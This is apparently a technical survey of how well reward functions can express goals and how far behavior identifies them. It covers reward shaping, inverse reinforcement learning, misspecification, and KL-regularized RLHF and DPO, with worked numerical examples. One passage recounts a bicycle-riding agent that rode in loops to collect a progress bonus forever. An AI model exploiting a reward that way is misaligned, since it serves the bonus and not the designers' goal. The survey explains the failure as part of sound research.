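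Weighted sums have a limitation on flat parts of the front. No weights make the coin toss the only optimum. With equal weights, it ties with both single projects, so training could end at any of the three.

Lu and colleagues also argue that the rewards are highly non-convex in a model's parameters. This can make training difficult, but it doesn't by itself make the front curve inward, because the front depends only on which policies the model can represent. The front curves inward only where the model can represent two policies but nothing as good as a mixture of them. Users may also dislike mixtures. A model that gives very long answers half the time and very short ones otherwise has a moderate average length but never gives a moderate answer. A reward for moderate length in each answer can fix that.

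Lu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on math problems. One of their methods multiplies the reward by a larger factor whenever the latest version of the model extends the front so far. With GRPO, a common training algorithm, and weights that favored accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and answers shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, while clarity improved. The factor is the same for every answer in a training step, so the relative weights of the objectives never change. Any gains must therefore come from the course of training rather than from trade-offs that fixed weights rule out.

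A second method changes the weights, and it outperformed the fixed-weight versions on all three objectives. But Lu and colleagues give another reason why this might help: some objectives are easier to learn, and with fixed weights, training keeps focusing on them after progress has stopped. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several nonlinear formulas also failed in practice, including one that put more weight on whichever objective was doing worst.

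### Avoiding risk

An ordinary reinforcement learner prefers a 50% chance of a total reward of 11 to a guaranteed 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model caution with a concave utility function, in which each additional unit adds less value than the last. With the square root, the guaranteed 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. Skalse and Abate asked whether a new Markov reward could produce totals with such a function already applied.

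They prove that it can't if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the totals under one are the totals under the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This change doesn't affect the choice between gambles, so the result rules out the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic forms of risk aversion.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and steps of types i, j and k have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. The totals are 2 for i forever, 1 for i once followed by j forever, and 0 for j forever. A cautious utility function assigns these totals utilities with a larger gap between 0 and 1 than between 1 and 2. But if the new rewards for i and j are x and y, the three new totals are 2x, x + y and 2y, which are always equally spaced. Adding type k does not change this. Repeating k forever also has a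 total of 1, so it must still tie with i once followed by j forever, which means k's new reward has to be (x + y)/2.

The general proof shows that such ties exist for every type of step. With a discount of at least 0.5, sequences of i and j can produce any total between the two extremes, much as sequences of binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1.

The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that can't occur in a given environment. If each state can be reached by only one path, the final state reveals the whole history, and a reward can apply any function to the total. In a single choice between a guaranteed 5 and a gamble, the designer can reward the safe action. Skalse and Abate set such cases aside because designing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work elsewhere.

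A concave utility of the total reward satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, unlike the variance penalty in the previous section. A Markov reward can therefore rank this goal correctly if the state records the time and the reward received so far.

### Keeping options open

An agent given the task "always be able to return to the start" must keep a return possible, but it doesn't have to return. Skalse and Abate call this a modal task, after the philosophical term for facts about what could or must happen. They represent it with a reward that depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

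If a door locks behind a robot, going through it should carry a penalty, but in an otherwise identical building where the door doesn't lock, it should not. The state and action are the same in both buildings, so an ordinary reward must assign them the same value. Skalse and Abate prove that each environment has an ordinary reward that gives the right ranking, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task's ranking never actually depends on the transition probabilities.

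"Inexpressible" here means that no single reward works in every environment, though a given building may still have one that works. Skalse and Abate reply that writing the right reward for one building means listing every state from which the start is reachable. Reinforcement learning is appealing largely because it works in environments nobody has mapped. Modal instructions could also make an agent more robust. If a simulation underestimates the danger of some state, an agent trained to stay well away from danger has more room for error.

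Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm that learns the necessary facts during training. To keep an agent away from states that are close to danger, the algorithm learns a second value function that measures how quickly the agent could reach an unsafe state if it tried, and subtracts this value from the ordinary reward. With a discount of 0.7 for the second value, the penalty is 1 when an unsafe state is one step away and 0.34 when it is four steps away. They did not implement or test the algorithm.

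### Seventeen ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues compared Markov rewards with 16 other ways to specify a goal, which they call formalisms. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Five of the formalisms can each express a ranking that the other four can't.

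| Formalism | What it measures | A goal that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, where the reward has a finite memory | Fetch coffee, then deliver it |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a logical statement about the whole run is true | Reach the exit eventually, however long it takes |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Maximize a factory's steady output, ignoring the start-up period |
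| Regularized reinforcement learning | Discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of the expected discounted reward | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better |

The goal of eventually reaching an exit shows why discounted rewards can't replace temporal logic. If an agent leaves with probability ε at each step, its probability of ever leaving is 1 when ε is above zero and 0 when ε is zero. Discounted values, with or without a reward machine, can't reproduce this jump because they always change smoothly as the policy changes. But temporal logic evaluates each run only as true or false, so it can't strictly order three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Limit averages can, but they ignore any difference that disappears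 after a finite time.

More expressive formalisms exist, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ones is practical to optimize in general. One of them applies an arbitrary function to the total reward of a run. With a discount of 0.1 and rewards of 0 or 1, a total of 1.011 means that the rewards began 1, 0, 1, 1, so the function can decode the entire history from the total. Computers store numbers with too little precision for this to work in practice. Another formalism applies an arbitrary function to the expected totals of many rewards. For full expressiveness, it may need one reward for each combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 rewards for 10 states and four actions.

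The paper doesn't measure how hard each formalism is to optimize. It also considers only policies that depend only on the current state. If policies can use the history, two of them can have the same occupancy measure but produce events in a different order. A reward machine can tell such policies apart, but a ranking of occupancy measures can't, even though it is one of the most expressive formalisms in the comparison.

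Subramani and colleagues also question whether the extra expressive power is worth having. Suppose there are finitely many trajectories and a goal depends only on the lottery over them. If no function of the trajectory can express that goal, the goal must violate continuity or independence. Someone who accepts both axioms therefore has little reason to want the ability to express such goals.

### Reward machines

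The finite memory of a reward machine is a set of states of its own, and events in the environment move the machine from one to another. For an office robot that has to fetch coffee and deliver it, three are enough:

- **No coffee.** When the robot reaches the coffee maker, the machine moves to "has coffee". The reward is 0.
- **Has coffee.** When the robot reaches the office, the machine moves to "done". The reward is 1.
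- **Done.** The episode ends.

Reaching the office earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it, so the reward depends on both the robot's position and the machine's state. The reward is Markov again in a larger environment whose states combine the two. On the 15-by-11 grid used for the office tasks in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026), this gives 495 states instead of 165.

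The machine can also speed up learning. Krug and Neider describe an existing algorithm, QRM, that keeps a separate table of action values for each machine state. After every step, it updates all the tables, using the reward the machine would have given in each state. A robot that walks into the office without coffee therefore also learns what reward the same move would have earned if it had been carrying coffee.

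Temporal logic can express the same task with the statement "eventually reach the coffee maker, and after that eventually reach the office". This statement is true however long delivery takes, whereas the machine's discounted reward is higher for faster delivery. *DeepDFA* (2026) explains how logical formulas about finite runs correspond to finite-state machines that can provide a learner's memory.

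Ordinary reward machines rely on a hand-written labeling function that reports events such as "reached the office". Krug and Neider replace the labels with conditions on the environment's state, such as a range of coordinates. Their system can also learn the machine from experience. It starts with a one-state machine, and whenever the predicted rewards differ from the actual ones, it looks for a new machine that fits all the mismatches so far. In their tests, Krug and Neider's machines performed as well as existing reward machines. *RM-VLM* (2026) instead builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and connects them to images.

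Finite memory still limits reward machines. A finite machine can't check that a robot has gone north by an arbitrary distance and then returned south by the same distance, because it would need a separate state for every possible distance. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) solve this in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* by letting the machine store the distance as a variable. This machine can have infinitely many states, which may make learning harder. Even unlimited memory would not help with the max-min goal for the two projects, because a reward machine still averages over the coin toss, and that average can't be higher than both outcomes.

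## 2016 to 2024: what behavior reveals about the reward behind it

A more expressive reward class covers more goals, but it also makes a goal harder to infer from behavior. A large enough class contains an explanation for anything a person might do, so watching the person rules out very little. A small class may leave only one candidate, but may not include the person's actual reward. Researchers who study identifiability, the extent to which behavior determines the reward behind it, have worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for each class and each kind of data.

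### Reward shaping

Some ambiguity exists because very different rewards can rank all policies identically. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of such rewards while studying shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to guide a learner. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

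The added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking stays the same. Shaping a reward of zero produces the trivial rewards of the form v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state).

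Other kinds of extra reward can produce unwanted behavior. In one experiment from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures in shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. With a potential, every path from the start gains the same total bonus, so a loop has no advantage. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only potential-based bonuses and rescaling are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

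Shaping is useful to a designer, but it limits what an observer can learn about the reward, because if R explains someone's behavior, so does every shaped version of R.

### Choosing the environments

Watching the same agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an experimenter who can choose the environments, like a psychologist who rearranges a maze for a mouse. They considered only rewards that depend on the current state, which rules out most shaping because shaping usually makes the reward depend on the next state too.

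Part of the remaining ambiguity is only a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal policies in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that two state rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they become identical after each is shifted and rescaled to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Constant rewards make every policy optimal, so no experiment can rule them out. Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to find the reward, up to shifting and rescaling, only if it isn't constant.

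More experiments can remove the rest of the ambiguity. Each new environment adds another set of Ng and Russell's inequalities, which rules out more rewards. An experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of environments.

A simple case shows why so few environments are enough. Suppose the best state has a reward of 1, the worst has a reward of 0, and the reward of state X is unknown. In X, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that moves it permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. It stays if the reward of X is greater than p and gambles if it is smaller. With p = 0.5, the agent's choice halves the range of possible values, and each further environment halves it again if p is set to the middle of the remaining range. Ten environments narrow the reward to a range of about 0.001. The same environments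 can include a separate gamble in each of the other states with unknown rewards, so all these rewards can be narrowed at once.

Experimenters usually have a limited set of environments to choose from. Amin and Singh show that, in this case, always picking the most informative environment next is within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy.

### The rewards that explain a noisy policy

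A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which actions are best. An agent that chooses with some randomness can also reveal how much better they are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyzed an agent that maximizes its reward f(s,a) plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step. Its only optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

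Here V(s) is the optimal value from state s, including the entropy bonus, and Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer can estimate π by watching but doesn't know V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can take its place:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

To check this, suppose that v is the optimal value. Then Q(s,a) equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The optimal value must also equal λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over the actions. This simplifies to v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which is v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation for the optimal value has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the optimal value and π is the optimal policy.

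If the agent gets an entropy bonus, every policy that gives all actions some probability is therefore the only optimal policy for some reward. Without the bonus, a randomized policy can never be the only optimal one. But the same formula means that behavior gives no information about v. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers and a policy fixes only n(k − 1) of them, which leaves one free number per state. A similar formula links a fine-tuned language model to its reward.

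For example, suppose a person in one of two states, A and B, can either stay there or switch to the other. The person switches 80% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table gives two of the rewards that explain this behavior.

| Move | Reward if v is 0 in both states | Reward if v is 10 in A and 0 in B |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| A to B | −0.22 | 9.78 |
| B to A | −0.22 | −9.22 |
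| B to B | −1.61 | −1.61 |

The two rewards lead to exactly the same behavior, even though the first looks like a mild taste for variety and the second looks like a strong wish to move from A to B and an equally strong reluctance to go back.

### What changes when only the state counts

Now suppose the reward can depend on the state but not on the action. The formula must then give the same f for every action in a state. Comparing each action a with a fixed action a₀ gives the condition

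λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ(E[v(s′) | s,a] − E[v(s′) | s,a₀]).

In the example, a is "go to B" and a₀ is "go to A". The right side is 0.9(v(B) − v(A)) in both states, so the person must go to B with the same probability from A as from B. No state reward explains the person who switches 80% of the time, because the left side is 1.39 in A and −1.39 in B. But if the person goes to B 80% of the time from both states, v(B) − v(A) must be 1.39/0.9, or 1.54, and the reward of B is also 1.54 higher than that of A. The smaller class explains far fewer policies, but each policy it does explain determines the reward up to a constant.

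State rewards cannot explain most policies in larger environments either. There are n(k − 1) equations, one for each state and each action other than a₀. There are n unknown values of v, but adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so the policies that state rewards can explain have at most n − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with n(k − 1) for all policies. With 10 states and four actions, that is at most 9 out of 30. A policy drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore meets the condition with probability zero.

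Cao and colleagues derive the same condition and describe it as nk equations in n unknowns. Their count includes the equations that compare a₀ with itself, which always hold. Excluding these matters when there are only two actions, because it leaves n equations in n unknowns. Most policies still have no solution, because the constant leaves only n − 1 effective unknowns.

When some state reward does fit, it is unique up to a constant if and only if the condition's solution for v is also unique up to a constant. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues turn this into a test on a diagram that links two states whenever an agent could reach either one in one step from the same state. The data identify the reward up to a constant if the links connect all the states, directly or through other states. They do not if, for instance, the agent always alternates between a morning group of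 states and an evening group. In that case, with γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every morning reward and subtracting 10 from every evening reward does not change behavior.

For policies that no state reward explains, Cao and colleagues also suggest choosing the v that comes closest to meeting the condition and putting it into the formula for f. The resulting reward still explains the policy exactly and depends on the action as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. For the person who switches 80% of the time, this selects the mild taste for variety.

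### A second discount factor

The action-dependent class is ambiguous because an immediate reward for an action can produce the same behavior as a future reward for the state it leads to. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for each step spent in B, and another gets 0.9 for choosing to go to B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, both go to B 71% of the time, because being in B one step later is worth 0.9 now. If γ were 0.5 for both, the first would go to B only 62% of the time, while the second would still go 71% of the time.

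Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two agents have different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a formula for its reward with an unknown function, v for one and ṽ for the other. If the agents have the same reward, the two formulas must agree for every state and action, which gives nk equations in 2n unknowns for n states and k actions. If the environments differ in the right way, either the equations determine the reward up to a constant or no single reward explains both agents.

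The precise condition concerns functions w and w̃ for which

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

in every state and for every action, where the tildes mark the second environment. The pair of environments identifies the reward if this equation always forces at least one of the functions to be constant. In the example with A and B, any two different discount factors meet the condition. They don't if the agent alternates between A and B whatever it does, since its actions then have no effect on the future.

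Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a reliable answer in practice. The person who values being in B would go there 71.1% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9 and 70.9% of the time with a discount factor of 0.89. A small error in estimating those frequencies could hide the difference.

A deadline can provide the same information as a second discount factor. If each action's reward stays the same until the deadline and nothing counts afterward, the person who values being in B has no reason to go there on the last step, but the person who values the choice itself still does. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the policy at each time before a known deadline determines the reward up to a constant.

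Amin and Singh could recover rewards only up to scale and a constant. Cao and colleagues also recover the scale. They assume that λ is known, so they can infer how large the differences in reward are from how random the behavior is.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this analysis to other kinds of data. They allow the reward to depend on the next state and assume unlimited data. For each data source, they ask which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same. Besides shaping, they use five kinds of change:

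- **Redistribution over next states** keeps the expected reward of each action in each state. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, one can add 5 to the reward for reaching X and subtract 5 from the reward for reaching Y.
- **Positive scaling** multiplies all rewards by the same positive number.
- **A zero-preserving monotonic change** keeps the order of the rewards for single transitions, and keeps zero at zero, but can change how far apart they are.
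- **An optimality-preserving change** keeps the same actions optimal in every state but can reorder the others. One picks new optimal values Ψ(s), then chooses rewards so that only the optimal actions attain them.
- **Masking** changes the rewards of certain transitions arbitrarily, such as those that can never happen.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving changes |
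| A noisy policy, as in Cao and colleagues | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact total rewards of complete runs | Shaping with zero potential at the start, masking of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all start states, masking of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Masking of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, masking of impossible transitions, and in some environments any zero-preserving monotonic change |

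The results for noisy policies also cover Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the optimal action value.

Comparing fragments of runs reveals more about the reward than comparing complete runs, because shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to a fragment, and this amount depends on where the fragment starts and stops. If all complete runs begin in the same state, shaping adds the same amount to each, so comparing them can't reveal the shaping.

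Noisy comparisons can also be more informative than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring fragment 2 to fragment 1 is

exp(βG₂)/(exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the fragments' total rewards. The logarithm of the odds is then β(G₂ − G₁). If β = 1 and someone prefers fragment 2 about 73% of the time, it is worth 1 more than fragment 1. Comparing a single transition with an empty fragment, whose total is zero, gives that transition's reward directly. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only which fragment is better. This advantage depends on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed way.

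Knowing only the order of the outcomes by reward can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the episode ends after one action, and the choice is between a safe action that earns 1 and a gamble that earns 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. If its higher reward were 1.5 instead of 3, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would average 0.75 and the safe action would be better.

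Most of the other sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Using the reward elsewhere is riskier. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability during training, and the learner's reward is x for reaching X and −x for reaching Y. The average is zero for every x, so x can't be inferred from a noisy policy. If the probability of X is 60% in the new environment, the average becomes 0.2x, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, whenever redistribution can't be detected from the data.

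Restricting the reward to depend only on the state and action formally removes the ambiguity, because the reward can no longer be redistributed. But this restriction can exclude the true reward. Suppose the person's true reward is 5 for X and −5 for Y. The learner assigns the action a reward of zero, which is the correct average during training. In the new environment the correct average is 1, but the learner still uses zero.

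### When the model of behavior is wrong

Inferring a reward also requires a model of how people turn rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such models will always be partly wrong. Most assume that people discount the future by a constant factor and are neutral toward risk, despite extensive evidence against both assumptions. Learning the model of behavior along with the reward doesn't easily solve this, because someone who always picks the best action under R acts exactly like someone who always picks the worst action under −R.

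This is a form of misspecification, in which the assumed link between reward and data is wrong. To measure its effect, we need to know when two rewards are effectively the same. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in an environment where every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when shaping, redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other.

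Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define a distance between two rewards. For each reward, they take the smallest version that shaping and redistribution can produce and scale it to length 1. The distance is half the length of the difference between the results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 between a trivial reward and a nontrivial one. A small distance limits how much value a person can lose when an agent optimizes the inferred reward instead of the true one.

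The positive theorem covers learners that assume either of the two noisy models, and it gives the condition under which a mistake in that assumption does no harm. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one if and only if, for every reward the person might have, they behave as the model predicts for some reward in the learner's class that is within ε of it.

The learner can therefore be very wrong about how noisy the person is and still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Suppose the person's λ is 1 and the learner assumes 2. The person's reward is log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], and the learner infers 2 log π(a|s) plus some shaping term. That is twice the person's reward, up to shaping, so both rewards rank all policies the same way. The same holds for a wrong β in the Boltzmann-rational model.

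A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior has no comparable guarantee. Even when the behavior is optimal, rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies very differently.

The negative theorem concerns a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor. If shaping doesn't change what the learner's model predicts, which is true of all the standard models, and actions have some effect on what happens next, then no error bound below 0.5 is possible, however close the assumed factor is to the right one.

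Skalse and Abate explain this with an environment where a person can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Whatever the original reward, adding 900 for the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtracting 1,000 for the step from s₁ to s₂ doesn't change the behavior of a person with a discount factor of 0.9, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.89, the same change makes the route through s₁ better by 900 − 890 = 10. Reversing the signs makes it worse by 10, and scaling up both amounts increases the effect.

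A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 therefore observes the same behavior from people whose rewards, by its own calculations, are almost opposite. The reward it infers must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them. Measuring the error with the person's own discount factor doesn't help, because the learner then treats some rewards as equivalent when they are very different for the person. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for any error in the assumed transition probabilities, using redistribution instead of shaping.

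These are worst-case results. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that small mistakes usually cause large errors. The example needs rewards of about 1,000 to change a decision by 10, and a learner that considers only moderate rewards, or prefers simple ones, may never infer anything so extreme. Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

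A similar caution applies to the result about small errors in the observed policy. A reward of 0.01 for one of two actions leads an agent with λ = 1 to choose it 50.25% of the time, and a reward of −0.01 leads to 49.75%. The two rewards rank the actions in opposite order, so their distance is 1, but a slight error in the observed frequencies can make one look like the other. If the agent's reward is that small, it loses little reward from the mistake. But excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large trivial reward can be added to both without changing either policy.

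Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the reward class can make the inference less sensitive, provided that the true reward is in the class. One example is the person who gets 1 for each step spent in B and goes there 71% of the time. A learner that allows only state rewards and assumes a discount factor of 0.5, which is far off, infers that B is worth 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 more than A. The learner gets the size of the reward wrong but still ranks the policies correctly.

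The person who gets 0.9 for choosing to go to B behaves the same way, so the learner again infers that B is the better state. This time the true reward is outside the class, but the fit is perfect and gives no sign of a problem. If someone then swaps what the two actions do, so that the one that led to B now leads to A, the learner expects the person to switch actions. Instead, the person keeps choosing the same action 71% of the time and usually ends up in A.

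## 2019 to 2024: language models held near a reference model

Developers of language models also infer a reward from people's choices. They usually train the model to maximize that reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model. With this penalty, as with an entropy bonus, a reward can make a randomized policy the only optimal one.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide reinforcement learning from human feedback into three stages:

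1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
2. Fit a reward model r(x,y) to people's choices between pairs of responses, where x is the prompt and y is the response.
3. Use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score under the reward model while keeping it close to the reference policy.

The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. This is the earlier formula for noisy comparisons, applied to whole responses and with the noise parameter set to 1. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

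σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The third stage looks for the policy π that maximizes the KL-regularized objective,

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

For a given prompt, the KL divergence is the sum of π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that are rare under π_ref. From here on, β is the weight of this penalty, not the noise parameter of earlier sections.

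According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near responses that the reward model can score accurately and stops the model from giving the same high-scoring response every time. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) traces the objective to control theory, and its use in language models to 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues. Some recent methods for training models to reason drop the penalty, so the earlier results about ordinary rewards apply to them.

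### The text so far as the state

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats writing a response as a decision problem with one step per token, which is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so the transitions are deterministic. There is usually no discount.

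The state therefore contains the whole history of the episode, so any function of the transcript is a Markov reward. The designer can compute this reward from the finished text and give it at the last token. The exclusive-or task was impossible because the state didn't record the previous action, but here the state always records it. Suppose a model may write either "color" or "colour" but must not mix the two in one response. A reward of 1 for consistent spelling and 0 for mixed spelling expresses this rule exactly.

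The number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. A reward model has to generalize across them with limited capacity, and its output can't depend on facts that don't affect the transcript. For now, suppose the reward can be any function of the prompt and the response.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so we can again treat the whole response as a single action, which simplifies the mathematics.

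### The optimum in closed form

For a single prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x,y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes π* as the reference policy "tilted" by the reward. The probability π* gives each response is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that rises with the response's reward.

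To find a reward for a desired policy π, turn the formula around:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x).

The number c(x) can have any value, as long as it is the same for every response to the prompt. Every policy that gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference is therefore the only optimal policy for some reward function. If the reference gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can make the model produce it, because any nonzero probability would make the penalty infinite.

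This is closely related to the formula that Cao and colleagues derived for agents with an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity that links them: the negative KL divergence equals the entropy of π plus the average of log π_ref. The penalty is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus of weight β plus an extra reward of β log π_ref for each response.

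Without the penalty, an optimal model would give only the response with the highest reward, or any mixture of responses tied for it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse because it ignores minority preferences. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. With β = 1, the optimal model gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, and without a penalty it always gives A.

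### Three responses in numbers

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference gives with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The designer wants (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) instead. With β = 1 and c(x) = 0, the rewards are

- ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the first response,
- ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.41 for the second,
- ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 for the third.

Multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards gives back the target.

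Halving β while leaving the rewards unchanged doubles the exponents, so the multipliers become 0.16, 0.44 and 9. The products are 0.08, 0.133 and 1.8, and dividing them by their sum gives about (0.04, 0.07, 0.89). The table compares this policy with three others.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
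| Target (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.39 | 0.39 | **0** | 0.20 |
| (0.04, 0.07, 0.89) | 0.92 | 1.14 | −0.22 | **0.35** |
| Always the third response | 1.10 | 1.61 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

The reward makes the target optimal only with this β and this reference. With β = 1 and a reference that gives all three responses equal probability, the same reward makes the optimal probabilities about (0.10, 0.16, 0.74). Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, note that dividing the objective by β doesn't change its optimum, so only the ratio r/β matters. A designer who halves β can therefore keep the target optimal by halving the rewards too.

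Fitting a reward model to comparisons leaves less freedom in setting the rewards, because the Bradley–Terry model ties the differences between rewards to how consistently people choose. The rewards in the example fit people who prefer the third response to the first 88% of the time, the third to the second 82%, and the second to the first 62.5%. The same choices would lead to a different policy under a different β, and they can't be used to determine which β is right.

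*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes setting the proportions without a reference model. The method divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, which makes outcomes occur in proportion to their original rewards. Rewards of 1, 1 and 3 would then give probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. But the divided reward depends on the policy as well as the response, so it isn't a reward function in the sense used so far.

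### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the inverted formula to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, substitutes β log(π/π_ref) + c(x) for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. The probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ becomes

σ( β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

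DPO adjusts the language model directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the current model ranks wrongly. After training, the model π is the optimal policy for the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref).

This form doesn't restrict the reward class if the reference model gives every response some probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward puts it in this form without changing the predicted choices or the optimal policy.

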